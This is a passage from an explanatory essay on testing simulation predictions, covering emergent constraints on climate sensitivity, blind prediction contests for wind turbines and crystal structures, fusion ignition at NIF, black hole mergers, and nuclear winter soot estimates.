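They then put the observed trend into the formula to get an estimate for the real climate. The estimate is uncertain partly because the models scatter around the line and partly because the observed trend is itself uncertain. The method assumes that a model that warmed quickly in the past will also do so in the future, which is reasonable if greenhouse gases dominate the forcing in both periods. Researchers usually start the trend between 1975 and 1981 because global sulphur pollution had stopped growing by about then. Increasing aerosol cooling could therefore no longer offset a strong response to greenhouse gases, as it did in the invented Model B.

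Several groups applied this method around 2020 and found that the models that warmed fastest fitted the record poorly. The IPCC combined their results with other evidence, including past climates and the physics of individual processes. Its best estimate of the transient climate response was 1.8°C, and it had 90% confidence that the value was between 1.2 and 2.4°C. It also adjusted its global temperature projections to fit this evidence, instead of averaging all the models equally as before.

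Many researchers who study the effects of climate change kept using the plain average. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned that this would exaggerate future warming. They advised researchers to use the IPCC's adjusted projections, or to keep only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2°C. Another option was to study the effects of a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it. A model that warms too fast may still simulate rainfall at 2°C reasonably well, so researchers using this approach need not discard it.

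### Natural variation in the grading period

The advice to discount fast-warming models depends on how well the observed trend represents the effect of forcing. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that natural variation held warming down between 1981 and 2014, a period that earlier researchers had used to grade the models. The tropical Pacific was often in a La Niña-like state in the later part of that period, which included the apparent pause in warming after 1998.

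To estimate the size of this effect, the group, led by Gergana Gyuleva of ETH Zurich, began with models that had each simulated the period several times. The average of a model's runs approximates its response to forcing, and each run's departure from that average is natural variation. The researchers then trained a statistical formula to predict the departure in global temperature from a map of that year's local temperatures:

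natural part of global temperature = sum over the map of (coefficient × local temperature anomaly)

They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, because neighbouring places have similar temperatures, which would make an ordinary fit unstable. Finally, they applied the formula to real temperature maps and subtracted the result from the observed record.

For 1981–2014, the correction raised the observed trend by 0.026°C per decade and the estimated transient climate response by 0.21°C. At that rate, an error of only 0.01°C per decade in the trend changes the estimate by about 0.08°C. For 1981–2024, the correction was only 0.010°C per decade, because the later years offset some of the earlier cooling. Gyuleva and colleagues conclude that estimates based on trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3°C too low, partly because of natural variation and partly because they didn't include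 2015–2024.

This procedure uses climate models to clean the data that researchers then use to evaluate climate models. It worked well on model families left out of its training, but, like the method of Aru and colleagues, it may count some forced change in the Pacific as natural variation. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge assuming that natural variation explains at least part of the mismatch between models and observations there.

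### Earth's energy imbalance

Like temperature, Earth's energy imbalance, the surplus of absorbed sunlight over outgoing heat, can distinguish between models. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* gives an average of 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–2018 and 1.12 for 2013–2025. Both averages are well above the half a watt per square metre in Hourdin and colleagues' 2017 account of tuning.

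Satellites in NASA's CERES programme have recorded Earth's energy imbalance continuously since 2001. Their unadjusted readings of its size are wrong by several watts per square metre, so scientists shift them to match measurements of heat entering the ocean. The satellites are much better at detecting changes from year to year.

Most models simulate too small an increase in the imbalance. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 30 models with the satellite data for 2001–2025. Thirteen matched the average size of the imbalance, but only ten matched its trend. The models tended to start the period above the observed values and end below them.

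Three kinds of error could explain the gap, corresponding to the three terms in a simple formula:

imbalance = forcing − (extra heat lost to space per degree × warming) + natural variation

Forcing may have grown faster in reality than in the models, for instance because countries cut aerosol pollution sooner than modellers assumed. The planet may also lose less extra heat per degree of warming than the models simulate, which would mean a higher climate sensitivity. Or natural variation may have temporarily increased the imbalance.

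Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that the trend in the total imbalance is a poor indicator of climate sensitivity, but that the trends in its two parts, absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat, are more informative. As the world warms, it loses snow, ice and, in many models, cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight. A warmer surface also sends more heat to space. In a model that warms quickly, both changes are large and partly cancel. Suppose absorbed sunlight rises by 0.9 watts per square metre per decade in a fast model and by 0.4 in a slow one, while outgoing heat rises by 0.5 in the fast model and not at all in the slow one. The imbalance then rises by 0.4 in both, so only the separate trends distinguish the models.

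Satellites show a strong rise in both absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat. Of the 37 models that Myhre and colleagues examined, all with a climate sensitivity below 2.5°C showed only weak trends in both. In a statistical comparison, every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, so this evidence counts against the lower part of that range. It is much weaker evidence that the sensitivity is very high, because results from models at 4°C or above varied widely.

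Myhre and colleagues also checked whether an error in aerosols or sea temperatures could explain why the low-sensitivity models didn't match the satellite measurements. One such model, NorESM2, still produced trends well below the satellite values when they gave it the observed sea temperatures. For models with a sensitivity of 2.5°C to match the rise in absorbed sunlight, the forcing from cleaner air would have to be at least 50% larger than estimated.

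Other researchers give aerosols a larger role. *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet* (Bernstein, 2025) describes a study that found cuts in East Asian pollution had added about 0.05°C per decade to global warming since 2010, which would account for most of the recent acceleration. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* reports that Seiji Yukimoto and others found that 15 models underestimated absorbed sunlight, especially after 2010. Yukimoto suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds respond to aerosols. If so, the imbalance should grow more slowly once aerosol levels settle. If clouds are responding to the warming itself, the imbalance could keep growing quickly, though Yukimoto says the group's results contradict this. Bimpiri and colleagues cite another study in which aerosols had very little effect on the trend, so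 the cause remains unsettled.

### Combining the two tests

Gyuleva and colleagues used the satellite evidence to build a second emergent constraint. They plotted each model's trend in absorbed sunlight against its trend in outgoing heat. The models fell close to a sloping line, with the faster-warming ones generally towards one end, so a model's position along the line gave a single number that could replace its temperature trend. This position correlated less strongly with the transient climate response than the temperature trend did (0.73 instead of 0.87), but natural variation affected the relationship less.

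Before any correction, the best estimate was 1.7°C using temperatures from 1981 to 2024 but 2.4°C using the satellite data, and no model matched both observed trends. Removing natural variation did little to reduce the disagreement. Using temperatures from 2001 onwards, the same years as the satellite data, brought the estimates closer, and one family of models then matched both trends. The researchers suggest that the real climate may have begun to respond more strongly, but they could not rule out that natural variation caused the higher estimate from the later years.

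*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) takes the range where the tests overlap, 1.9 to 2.6°C, and uses its midpoint, 2.25°C, as the best estimate. This is 25% above the IPCC's 1.8°C. Keeping to the longer temperature record, which the paper calls the statistically conservative choice, would have lowered the upper limit to 2.3°C.

The new range is narrower than the IPCC's, but this is weak evidence that scientists now know the answer more precisely. The new range is the overlap between the ranges from two tests, so it would have been even narrower if the tests had disagreed more. Using the overlap makes sense if the best models are those that pass both tests, but almost no models did. Gyuleva and colleagues call the range an "informed guess", and Gyuleva told Aris that it needs confirmation from other sources of evidence.

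Aris also reports the reactions of other climate scientists. Drew Shindell of Duke University thought removing natural variation was a valuable step, but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales found the conclusion plausible, and expected the recent jump in temperature to raise the estimates whatever method scientists used. But he said that doing better would require better models. This applies to every emergent constraint, because an error shared by all the models can shift the whole line without increasing the scatter around it.

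Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, found only a slight increase. They compared average temperatures in 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, using 31 models and four temperature records. Averaging over eleven years removes most of the effect of a single El Niño, but not variation that lasts for decades. Their best estimate was 1.81°C, and they concluded that the record years of 2023 and 2024 did not justify raising the IPCC's range.

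| Estimate | Evidence | Best estimate (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | Several kinds | 1.8 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Boardman and colleagues | Temperature, 1975–2024, eleven-year averages | 1.81 | 1.28–2.33 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature, 1981–2024, uncorrected | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature, 2001–2024, natural variation removed | 2.0 | up to 2.6 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Sunlight and heat, 2001–2024, uncorrected | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |
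| Gyuleva and colleagues | Overlap of both tests | 2.25 | 1.9–2.6 |

The two groups nearly agree for the full period since about 1980. Most of the difference between their conclusions comes from the choice of years and the use of satellite data. The temperature record used also matters. Boardman and colleagues' estimate is about 0.1°C higher than those from around 2020, mainly because the Met Office and its partners had since revised their record to show more warming this century.

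Different methods can lead to different judgments of a model, even with the same satellite data. In 2023 Earth's energy imbalance reached a record 1.8 watts per square metre. Myhre and colleagues plotted one run of each model and found that none reached that value in 2023. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 runs and found it within the simulated range. They also judged the models by the average size of the imbalance instead of its trend, which favoured climate sensitivities of 3 to 5°C. In the simple model they used for comparison, a sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to a transient climate response of about 1.8°C, so their result is compatible with the IPCC's best estimate as well as with higher values. Because the simulated imbalance was first above the observed one and then below it, Bimpiri and colleagues think natural variation or incorrect forcing explains the difference in trends better than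 a sensitivity that is too low.

They also found a model that matched the trend for the wrong reason. The imbalance in KACE, a Korean model, hardly grew before or after 2015 but jumped that year, when the simulation switched from historical forcing to an assumed future path. The jump produced a trend close to the observed one. A ranking based on the trend alone would have placed KACE among the best models.

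### The claim that models overstate warming

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, who argued that climate models generally overstate warming at the surface and overstate it even more in the air above. They also argued that estimates based on observations give a lower and narrower range of climate sensitivity than models do.

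A number of sixth-round models have warmed too fast since the 1970s, and most models show too much warming high above the tropics. But the IPCC had already discounted the fastest-warming models in 2021, so its projections do not include all of their excess warming. It projected about 4.4°C of warming by late this century for the highest emissions path, and Boardman and colleagues get 4.3°C using observed temperatures up to 2024.

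The argument for low sensitivity is weaker. Sensitivity estimates based on past warming are too low if the unusual pattern of Pacific temperatures has temporarily slowed the warming, and low-sensitivity models reproduce the satellite trends worst.

In September 2025 more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a detailed reply accusing the review of using data selectively and misrepresenting the research it cited. Hausfather had already objected to how the review used the 2020 check of old projections. It reproduced a chart from the 2020 paper to argue that models had overestimated the rise in carbon dioxide, but left out the paper's main finding that most of the projections had predicted warming well. The models also took those carbon dioxide levels as assumptions rather than calculating them.

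The same generation of models can look too hot or too cool, depending on the period and the quantity compared. Many of these models warmed too much between 1981 and 2014, but most have shown too small a rise in Earth's energy imbalance since 2001. Fan and colleagues measured the electron's magnetism without looking at the theoretical value, to keep it from influencing their choices. Climate scientists already know the temperature record, but they could decide now which years and data to use and how to treat natural variation, then apply those decisions to observations from the next decade. Doing this for the energy imbalance requires continued satellite measurements, and several of the satellites are due to be decommissioned, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

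## Predictions made before the experiment in engineering, chemistry and physics

Engineers and chemists, who can often run the experiment itself, test simulations in blind contests. The organiser describes an experiment to several teams, collects their predictions, and then compares them with the measurement. Some organisers do the experiment before collecting predictions, which is acceptable as long as nobody who makes a prediction can see the result until every team has submitted.

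These contests are the fairest measure of how well simulation works when nobody has tested its output. Modellers who don't know the answer cannot tune their models to it, deliberately or by accident. The organisers also publish the bad predictions along with the good ones. In ordinary research, a team whose simulation disagrees with a measurement may correct the program before publishing, or never publish, so readers see more agreement than there was.

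### A wind turbine in a wind tunnel

Engineers greatly improved their computer models of wind turbines in the 1990s, but field tests showed that the forces on real blades were more complicated than engineers had assumed. Natural wind constantly changes speed and direction, which makes it hard to tell what caused a given force. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory therefore put a test turbine with a ten-metre rotor into a NASA wind tunnel, the largest in the world, where the air speed stayed within 0.25% of its nominal value. Pressure measurements taken a week apart were almost identical.

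Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001), in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*, describe the blind contest that followed. The laboratory finished its measurements in May 2000 and presented a comparison with the predictions at a meeting in December. Thirty experts from 18 organisations, using 19 modelling tools, predicted the turbine's behaviour in up to 20 cases with different wind speeds and directions. All received the same detailed description of the turbine.

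Most of the tools divided each blade into short strips and looked up the forces on each strip in tables from wind-tunnel tests of a non-rotating wing section. Air flows differently over a rotating blade, especially near the hub and the tip, so the modellers had to choose which tables to use and how to correct them. The laboratory deliberately left these choices to them because turbine designers face the same ones.

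In the easiest case, a wind of 7 metres per second blew straight at the rotor and air flowed smoothly over the whole blade. The predicted power still ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured power, and the predicted force bending the blades ranged from 85% to 150%. In stronger winds, where air meets the blades at a steeper angle and breaks away from their surface (stall), the predicted power ranged from 30% to 275% of the measured power.

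One reason power is harder to predict than bending is that it depends on the difference between two forces. Lift pushes the blade round, while drag holds it back. If the air meets the plane of the rotor at an angle φ, then

turning force = lift × sin φ − drag × cos φ

bending force = lift × cos φ + drag × sin φ

Suppose a stalled strip of blade has an angle of 20°, a lift of 0.9 and a drag of 0.2 (invented values, in arbitrary units). The turning force is 0.120 and the bending force is 0.914. If a modeller sets the drag 25% too high, the calculated turning force falls by 39%, but the calculated bending force rises by only 2%.

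Some modellers predicted the right total by luck, because they overestimated the forces on one part of the blade and underestimated them on another. A designer who relied on such a prediction would strengthen the wrong parts of the blade. The measured values were often close to the average of all the predictions, evidently because averaging cancelled some of the errors that the tools did not share. A designer with only one tool cannot average out errors this way.

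One entry did much better than the rest when the wind blew straight at the rotor. It solved the equations of fluid flow around the blade in three dimensions, and it predicted the forces along the blade well even in deep stall. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the predicted forces were accurate at many points and several wind speeds. A single lucky success would be less surprising, since if each of 19 tools had a 10% chance of one, the chance of at least one would be 86%. The program needed days of computing for a single case and could not handle wind from an angle, and its user reported poor results with some other blade shapes. Three other entries also solved equations of fluid flow, at least in part, but did not stand out.

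After the contest, the laboratory planned to share its measurements so that modellers could improve their tools. Anyone who now tests a program on the same turbine can therefore know the measurements beforehand. *Modeling dynamic stall on wind turbine blades under rotationally augmented flow fields*, for example, reports good qualitative agreement between a later stall model and the measurements in many cases, provided the model corrects for the blade's rotation. Similar agreement in a second blind contest would be stronger evidence of progress.

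Engineers built working turbines despite these errors. According to Simms and colleagues, designers added safety margins for forces they could not predict, which made some parts heavier than necessary. One European participant said that the industry in Europe was moving away from turbines that rely on stall to limit their power, because the forces on them were so hard to predict. Designers can manage with an inaccurate simulation if they can add large margins or avoid the conditions in which it fails.

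### How molecules pack into crystals

The same molecules can often pack into several different crystal forms, called polymorphs. A form that appears late in a drug's development can disrupt production or change how much of the drug the body absorbs, so chemists try to predict a substance's possible forms from its chemical formula.

To predict a crystal's structure, chemists first generate many possible arrangements and calculate the energy of each. The arrangement with the lowest energy should be the most stable, but others within a few kilojoules per mole may also form. That difference is only about a hundredth of the energy of a single bond between two carbon atoms, so the calculation has to be very precise. Quantum mechanics determines the energies, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for a whole crystal. Chemists instead sort through millions of candidates with quicker formulas,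 then use an approximation called density functional theory for the most promising ones. The standard calculation leaves out how crystals start and grow, and often the effects of temperature.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps a database of known crystal structures, has organised blind tests of methods for predicting crystal structures since 1999, using structures that other laboratories have not yet published. In the second test, in 2001, several groups correctly predicted the structures of two small, rigid molecules, but none succeeded with a larger one that had a freely rotating part. In the fourth test, one group's first choice was correct for all four targets. The organisers then chose harder targets, so success rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

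Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, report on the latest round, which ran from October 2020 to June 2022 and had seven targets:

| Target | Crystal forms known at the start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule with silicon and iodine, for electronics | 1 | Bulky side groups that can take different positions |
| Copper compound | 1 | Contains a metal, which is unusual for these methods |
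| Small, nearly rigid molecule | 1 | Three molecules with different surroundings in the repeating unit |
| Mixed crystal of cannabinol and tetramethylpyrazine | 2 | Groups also had to predict the ratio of the ingredients |
| Small, flexible agrochemical | 2 | Flexible shape |
| Drug candidate | 8 | Very flexible shape and many forms |
| Morpholine salt | 2 | More than one component |

Many groups generated the observed structures of the small agrochemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. For the nearly rigid molecule, the organisers also supplied a powder X-ray diffraction pattern, which allowed groups to identify the structure.

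In this part of the test, a group could submit 1,500 structures for each target, compared with only three in the first few tests, and it succeeded if the observed structure was among them. Finding the right structure among 1,500 shows that the method searches well, but a chemist would still need to know which one to expect. The organisers tested this separately, and *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction: structure ranking methods* (2024) describes how 22 groups ranked standard sets of structures by stability.

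Two groups predicted disorder, in which part of a molecule takes different positions in different places in a crystal. The organisers had neither asked for predictions of disorder nor told the groups to expect it. No one had predicted disorder in a blind test before.

The experimental results needed checking too. While the test was running, chemists tried about 150 ways of crystallising the molecule containing silicon and iodine. They found a second form, which is more stable at room temperature, but nobody could determine its structure. Later, the chemists who had supplied the original crystal found that it contained a substantial bromine impurity. They repeated the measurement with pure material and found only small differences in the structure.

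An unobserved structure on a group's list is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because chemists may find it later. But the methods always generate many structures that no one has seen, which makes the predictions hard to refute. Agreement between groups gives the predictions only partial support. After the third test, Bouke van Eijck compared the groups' lists and found that most structures from one method were missing from the others, so every method was probably overlooking plausible structures. In the seventh test, some methods produced largely the same structures, which suggests a more complete search but does not show that the calculated energies are right.

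According to Hunnisett and colleagues, most of the 20 largest drug and agrochemical companies now routinely use crystal structure prediction to complement laboratory searches for new forms. They have good reason to continue those searches, because a missed polymorph can be expensive.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

Contests are possible because many teams can simulate a turbine or a molecule at moderate cost. Some experiments are so large that only one laboratory can do them, and there may be only one prominent prediction to check. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen about two millimetres wide until its atoms fuse. Fusion produces fast helium nuclei (alpha particles), which heat the fuel further. Ignition means fusion releases more energy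 than the lasers delivered.

Before the National Ignition Facility (NIF) opened in 2009, physicists had developed their models with less powerful lasers, such as Nova, whose energy was about 120 kilojoules. According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, these models predicted that pulses of 1.8 megajoules, 15 times as much energy, should cause ignition. The campaign to achieve ignition ended on 30 September 2012 without success. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* explains that the planners set the specifications knowing that they did not understand all the physics or all the materials.

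Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised the views of outside experts a few months before the campaign ended. They praised the laser, the instruments and the capsules, and blamed the models. The best simulation programs had predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least show strong heating by alpha particles, but a measure of progress that should have reached 1 stood at 0.1. Three things went differently from the simulations:

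- **The X-rays.** They drove the capsule less effectively than expected. To match the observed motion, modellers had to adjust the X-ray intensity by up to 60%, by amounts that changed during the shot. Better data on how the capsule's shell behaves under pressure later reduced the correction to about 20%.
- **Mixing.** Material from the shell contaminated the fuel sooner than predicted. The fusion output dropped sharply once the shell moved inwards faster than 300 kilometres per second, and the design required 370.
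- **Asymmetry.** The fuel ended up denser at the capsule's poles, so the implosion was uneven.

Researchers later found another cause in the "tent", a plastic membrane about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick that held the capsule in place. It disturbed the implosion far more than they had expected. Clark, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, added the tent and other defects to simulations of earlier shots. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce their results for a shot in March 2012:

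| Simulation | Neutrons produced (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Perfect capsule and even X-rays | 33,000 |
| Rough surfaces only | about 6,600 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 |
| Tent only | 2,200 |
| All defects, in two dimensions | 1,100 |
| All defects, in three dimensions | 600 |
| Measured | 420 |

The simulation of a perfect capsule gave almost 80 times the measured number of neutrons, and the most complete simulation gave about 1.4 times. But the researchers ran these simulations after the shot, when they knew the result, and had adjusted the simulated X-rays to match the implosion's measured speed and timing. This adjustment does not guarantee the right output. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports that earlier simulations of the shots, which were as detailed as possible, consistently predicted three to ten times too much fusion. Adding the missing defects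 therefore did improve the simulations.

Clark and colleagues applied the same method to a newer, more stable type of implosion. The results roughly agreed with the measurements, but the simulated fuel was too cool and usually too compressed. This was another case of the Duhem problem, because they could not tell whether the physics was wrong or their information about the capsule and the X-rays was incomplete.

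### Correcting the model with earlier shots

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs the facility, came close to ignition in August 2021 with a shot that released 1.35 megajoules. Repeats of the same design released less, because small flaws in the capsules and the laser pulses varied from shot to shot. Kustowski and colleagues used this variation to predict how a new design would perform:

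1. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different values for eight uncertain inputs, including the strength and evenness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing. They then trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step needed about a million runs.
2. For each real shot, they worked out which inputs would reproduce the measurements.
3. They combined these inputs into a statistical description of how much conditions vary between shots.
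4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to fit them, and applied the same variation.

The predicted chance of ignition was 48% for the new design, compared with 7% for the design from 2021. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives different figures, 50.2% and 17.3%, and says the team showed its prediction to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

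This success supports the model, but how strongly depends on what it is compared with. If the new design had been no better than the old one, the chance of ignition would have been 7% or 17%, so the result favours the model by a factor of three to seven. But it does not favour the model over a guess that the chances were even. The energy prediction is better evidence, because the team had expected two to three times the 2021 record and the shot released 2.3 times that record. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, warned that one good prediction does not validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with the predictions.

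The published probability has since risen. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave ignition a probability of more than 70% before the experiment. But Imperial College London's talk announcement, *Predicting fusion ignition*, puts the figure at around 50% a week before the shot, in line with the laboratory's earlier accounts. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from 50 to 70%, which may explain the difference. If the team made those changes after seeing the result, only the figure of about 50% is a blind prediction.

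### Merging black holes

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that two black holes orbiting each other lose energy to gravitational waves, spiral inwards and merge. Nobody can solve the theory's equations exactly for the last moments, so physicists simulate those moments on computers. They first simulated a complete merger in 2005, ten years before anyone detected a gravitational wave.

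In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a wave that rose in pitch and strength for a fraction of a second and then died away, as in the simulations. When physicists subtracted the best-fitting wave predicted by the theory, what remained looked like detector noise. They had chosen the masses and spins of the black holes to fit the recording, so they had not predicted this particular wave in advance. But the theory determines the shape of the wave for every combination of masses and spins, and most conceivable signals would match none of these shapes, so the match is evidence for the simulations.

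Simulated mergers also guide the analysis of the data. Physicists find weak signals by comparing the noisy recording with a large collection of predicted waves, so they might miss a wave unlike any in the collection. They work out the masses of the black holes from the predicted wave that fits best. If general relativity were slightly wrong, they might get slightly wrong masses and still see a good fit.

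*How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2025) examines when a measurement's dependence on theory leads to circular reasoning. Almost every measurement depends on some theory, and this is usually harmless. The reasoning becomes circular when people use a measurement as evidence for a claim they had to assume in order to make the measurement. For example, using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated is circular, because the thermometer works only if mercury expands. Scientists can escape this circle by checking the mercury thermometer against a different kind of thermometer.

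Physicists have an independent check on the detection itself. A search for any brief disturbance that reaches both detectors, whatever its shape, also found the 2015 signal, so the theory of merging black holes did not create it. Physicists have no such check on the masses and spins, because nobody has another way to measure those black holes. Doboszewski and Elder regard this as the hardest case, particularly when physicists use the same results to test general relativity, though they think other strategies can reduce the risk. An astronomer who only wants to know how heavy black holes usually are can accept the theory and avoid this problem.

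### Why some predictions did better than others

| Case | Distance from earlier tests | Processes that the models approximated or left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Small | Stall, and flow near the hub and tip | Power from 25% to 275% of measured |
| Crystals | Smaller for simple molecules than for complex ones | Exact energies, temperature, crystal growth | Many successes with the small agrochemical, few with complex targets |
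| Ignition, 2009–2012 | Large (15 times Nova's energy) | X-ray drive, mixing, the tent | No ignition |
| Ignition, 2022 | Small (8% more laser energy than in 2021) | The same kinds of process, corrected with shot data | Ignition, after a forecast of about 50% |
| Black holes | Large (much stronger gravity) | Almost none | Close match |

The quality of the governing theory does not explain these differences. Experiments had thoroughly tested the equations of fluid flow and quantum mechanics, yet many predictions based on them failed. General relativity had passed its earlier tests mostly in much weaker gravity, but the simulations based on it did best. The weaknesses were in other steps between theory and result.

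Processes that the simulations could not compute directly explain the results better. Two black holes in empty space involve only gravity, so physicists can solve the governing equations without a separate formula for processes such as stall or mixing. They need to know only the masses, spins and orbit. The turbine modellers simulated a familiar kind of machine in steady wind, but most relied on corrected tables, and even the easiest case produced large errors.

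When a model does contain unresolved processes, it matters a great deal how far the prediction is from earlier tests. The fusion models failed when physicists used them to extrapolate from much smaller lasers, but did well at predicting the result of a design close to one that had already been fired several times. This agrees with the evidence from models tested outside the conditions they were fitted to. However, these few cases differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much each factor matters.

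The ignition and black-hole cases are also famous, which makes them a selected sample. Suppose scientists make 100 simulation-only predictions and 30 are right. If people remember half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, they will remember 15 successes and 7 failures and think simulation is right about two thirds of the time. The bias can also go the other way, since a failure as expensive as the first ignition campaign attracts attention. Nobody can estimate a success rate from such cases without knowing how many other predictions people have forgotten.

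Blind contests avoid this bias among the entries, but not in the choice of subject. Experts choose whether to take part, and organisers tend to choose problems that are difficult but not hopeless. Contests also exist only where someone can do the experiment. Modellers in those fields regularly learn from their mistakes, so they may predict better than equally skilled modellers who never see the experimental result.

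## Predictions that cannot be tested directly: nuclear winter and untested warheads

Predictions about the aftermath of a nuclear war cannot be tested in a blind contest. The best known is nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight for years. Scientists proposed it in the 1980s, with a war between the superpowers in mind. In 2007 Alan Robock and others simulated a much smaller war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. They assumed 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, which together have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, and still found years of cooling and reduced rainfall.

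The prediction depends on six links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | Tested support | What modellers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the firebombed cities of the Second World War | Modern cities burn in a similar way |
| Soot produced | Surveys of buildings, laboratory and wildfire measurements | The amount of fuel and the share that becomes soot |
| Height reached | The physics of rising hot air, wildfire plumes | How hot the fires are, and how moist the air is |
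| Time aloft | Volcanic haze and wildfire smoke | The make-up of the smoke and how much of it rain removes |
| Cooling | The physics of sunlight and heat, volcanic eruptions | Clouds and oceans respond as simulated to far more particles |
| Crop loss | The known effects of frost and lack of light | How farming and trade respond to a sudden shock |

The best-supported step in the nuclear winter prediction is that smoke would cool the climate. Physicists understand well how particles block sunlight, and the haze from Mount Pinatubo's eruption cooled the world about as much as James Hansen's group had forecast. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, calls scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" but finds that they understand fires, ecosystems and society much less well.

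### How much soot, and how high

The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is a product of several factors:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per area × share burned × soot per kg of fuel × share that escapes rain

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 km², the area that burned at Hiroshima. Every square metre holds 240 kg of fuel, all of it burns, 2% of it turns into soot, and rain removes a fifth of the soot. The total is then

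1.3 billion m² × 240 kg/m² × 1 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 5 billion kg

This is 5 million tonnes of soot, the amount several groups have assumed for a war between India and Pakistan. The fuel load and soot yield used here are only illustrative, though. If the fuel, the soot yield and the share that escapes rain were each half as large, the total would be about 0.6 million tonnes.

The amount of fuel in a city is hard to estimate. Brian Toon, Robock and others estimated it from population, assuming about 11 tonnes of combustible material per person in rich countries and half as much in poorer ones. The National Academies cite a later study of Washington, D.C., that found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. They also cite a survey of homes in the Indian city of Kanpur, which averaged 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor. If five-storey blocks of such homes covered half the ground,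 the city would hold 75 kg per square metre of land. Toon's group estimated 126 to 945 kg per square metre for the 50 main urban targets in India and Pakistan.

The amount of fuel also affects the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air that draws in wind from all sides. The wartime cases suggest that a firestorm requires at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, light winds, and half the buildings in an area burning at once. Of the only two cities attacked with nuclear weapons, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. Nagasaki's fire covered only about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because of hills, firebreaks and a lack of fuel.

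The height smoke reaches matters because rain removes it from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. In the dry stratosphere above, particles can stay for years. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 rose to an estimated 9 to 12 km, but over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 km. Smoke there would probably have to rise the remaining distance by self-lofting, in which dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the surrounding air until it rises.

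Rain could remove much of the soot before then. Fresh soot repels water, but soot from wildfires starts to take it up within a day or two. The National Academies report that no one has measured how rain removes soot from nuclear fires.

### Two simulations of the same war

Two groups have simulated the same war between India and Pakistan and reached opposite conclusions. Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague published *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* in 2014. Jon Reisner and others at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, published *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* in 2018. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their assumptions.

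| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100, each of 15 kilotons | The same |
| Fuel | Estimated from population | A suburb of Atlanta, about 10 kg per m² |
| Fire | Firestorms | Many fires merging, but no firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Initial height | Set at 9 to 13.5 km | Calculated, mostly below 9 km |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
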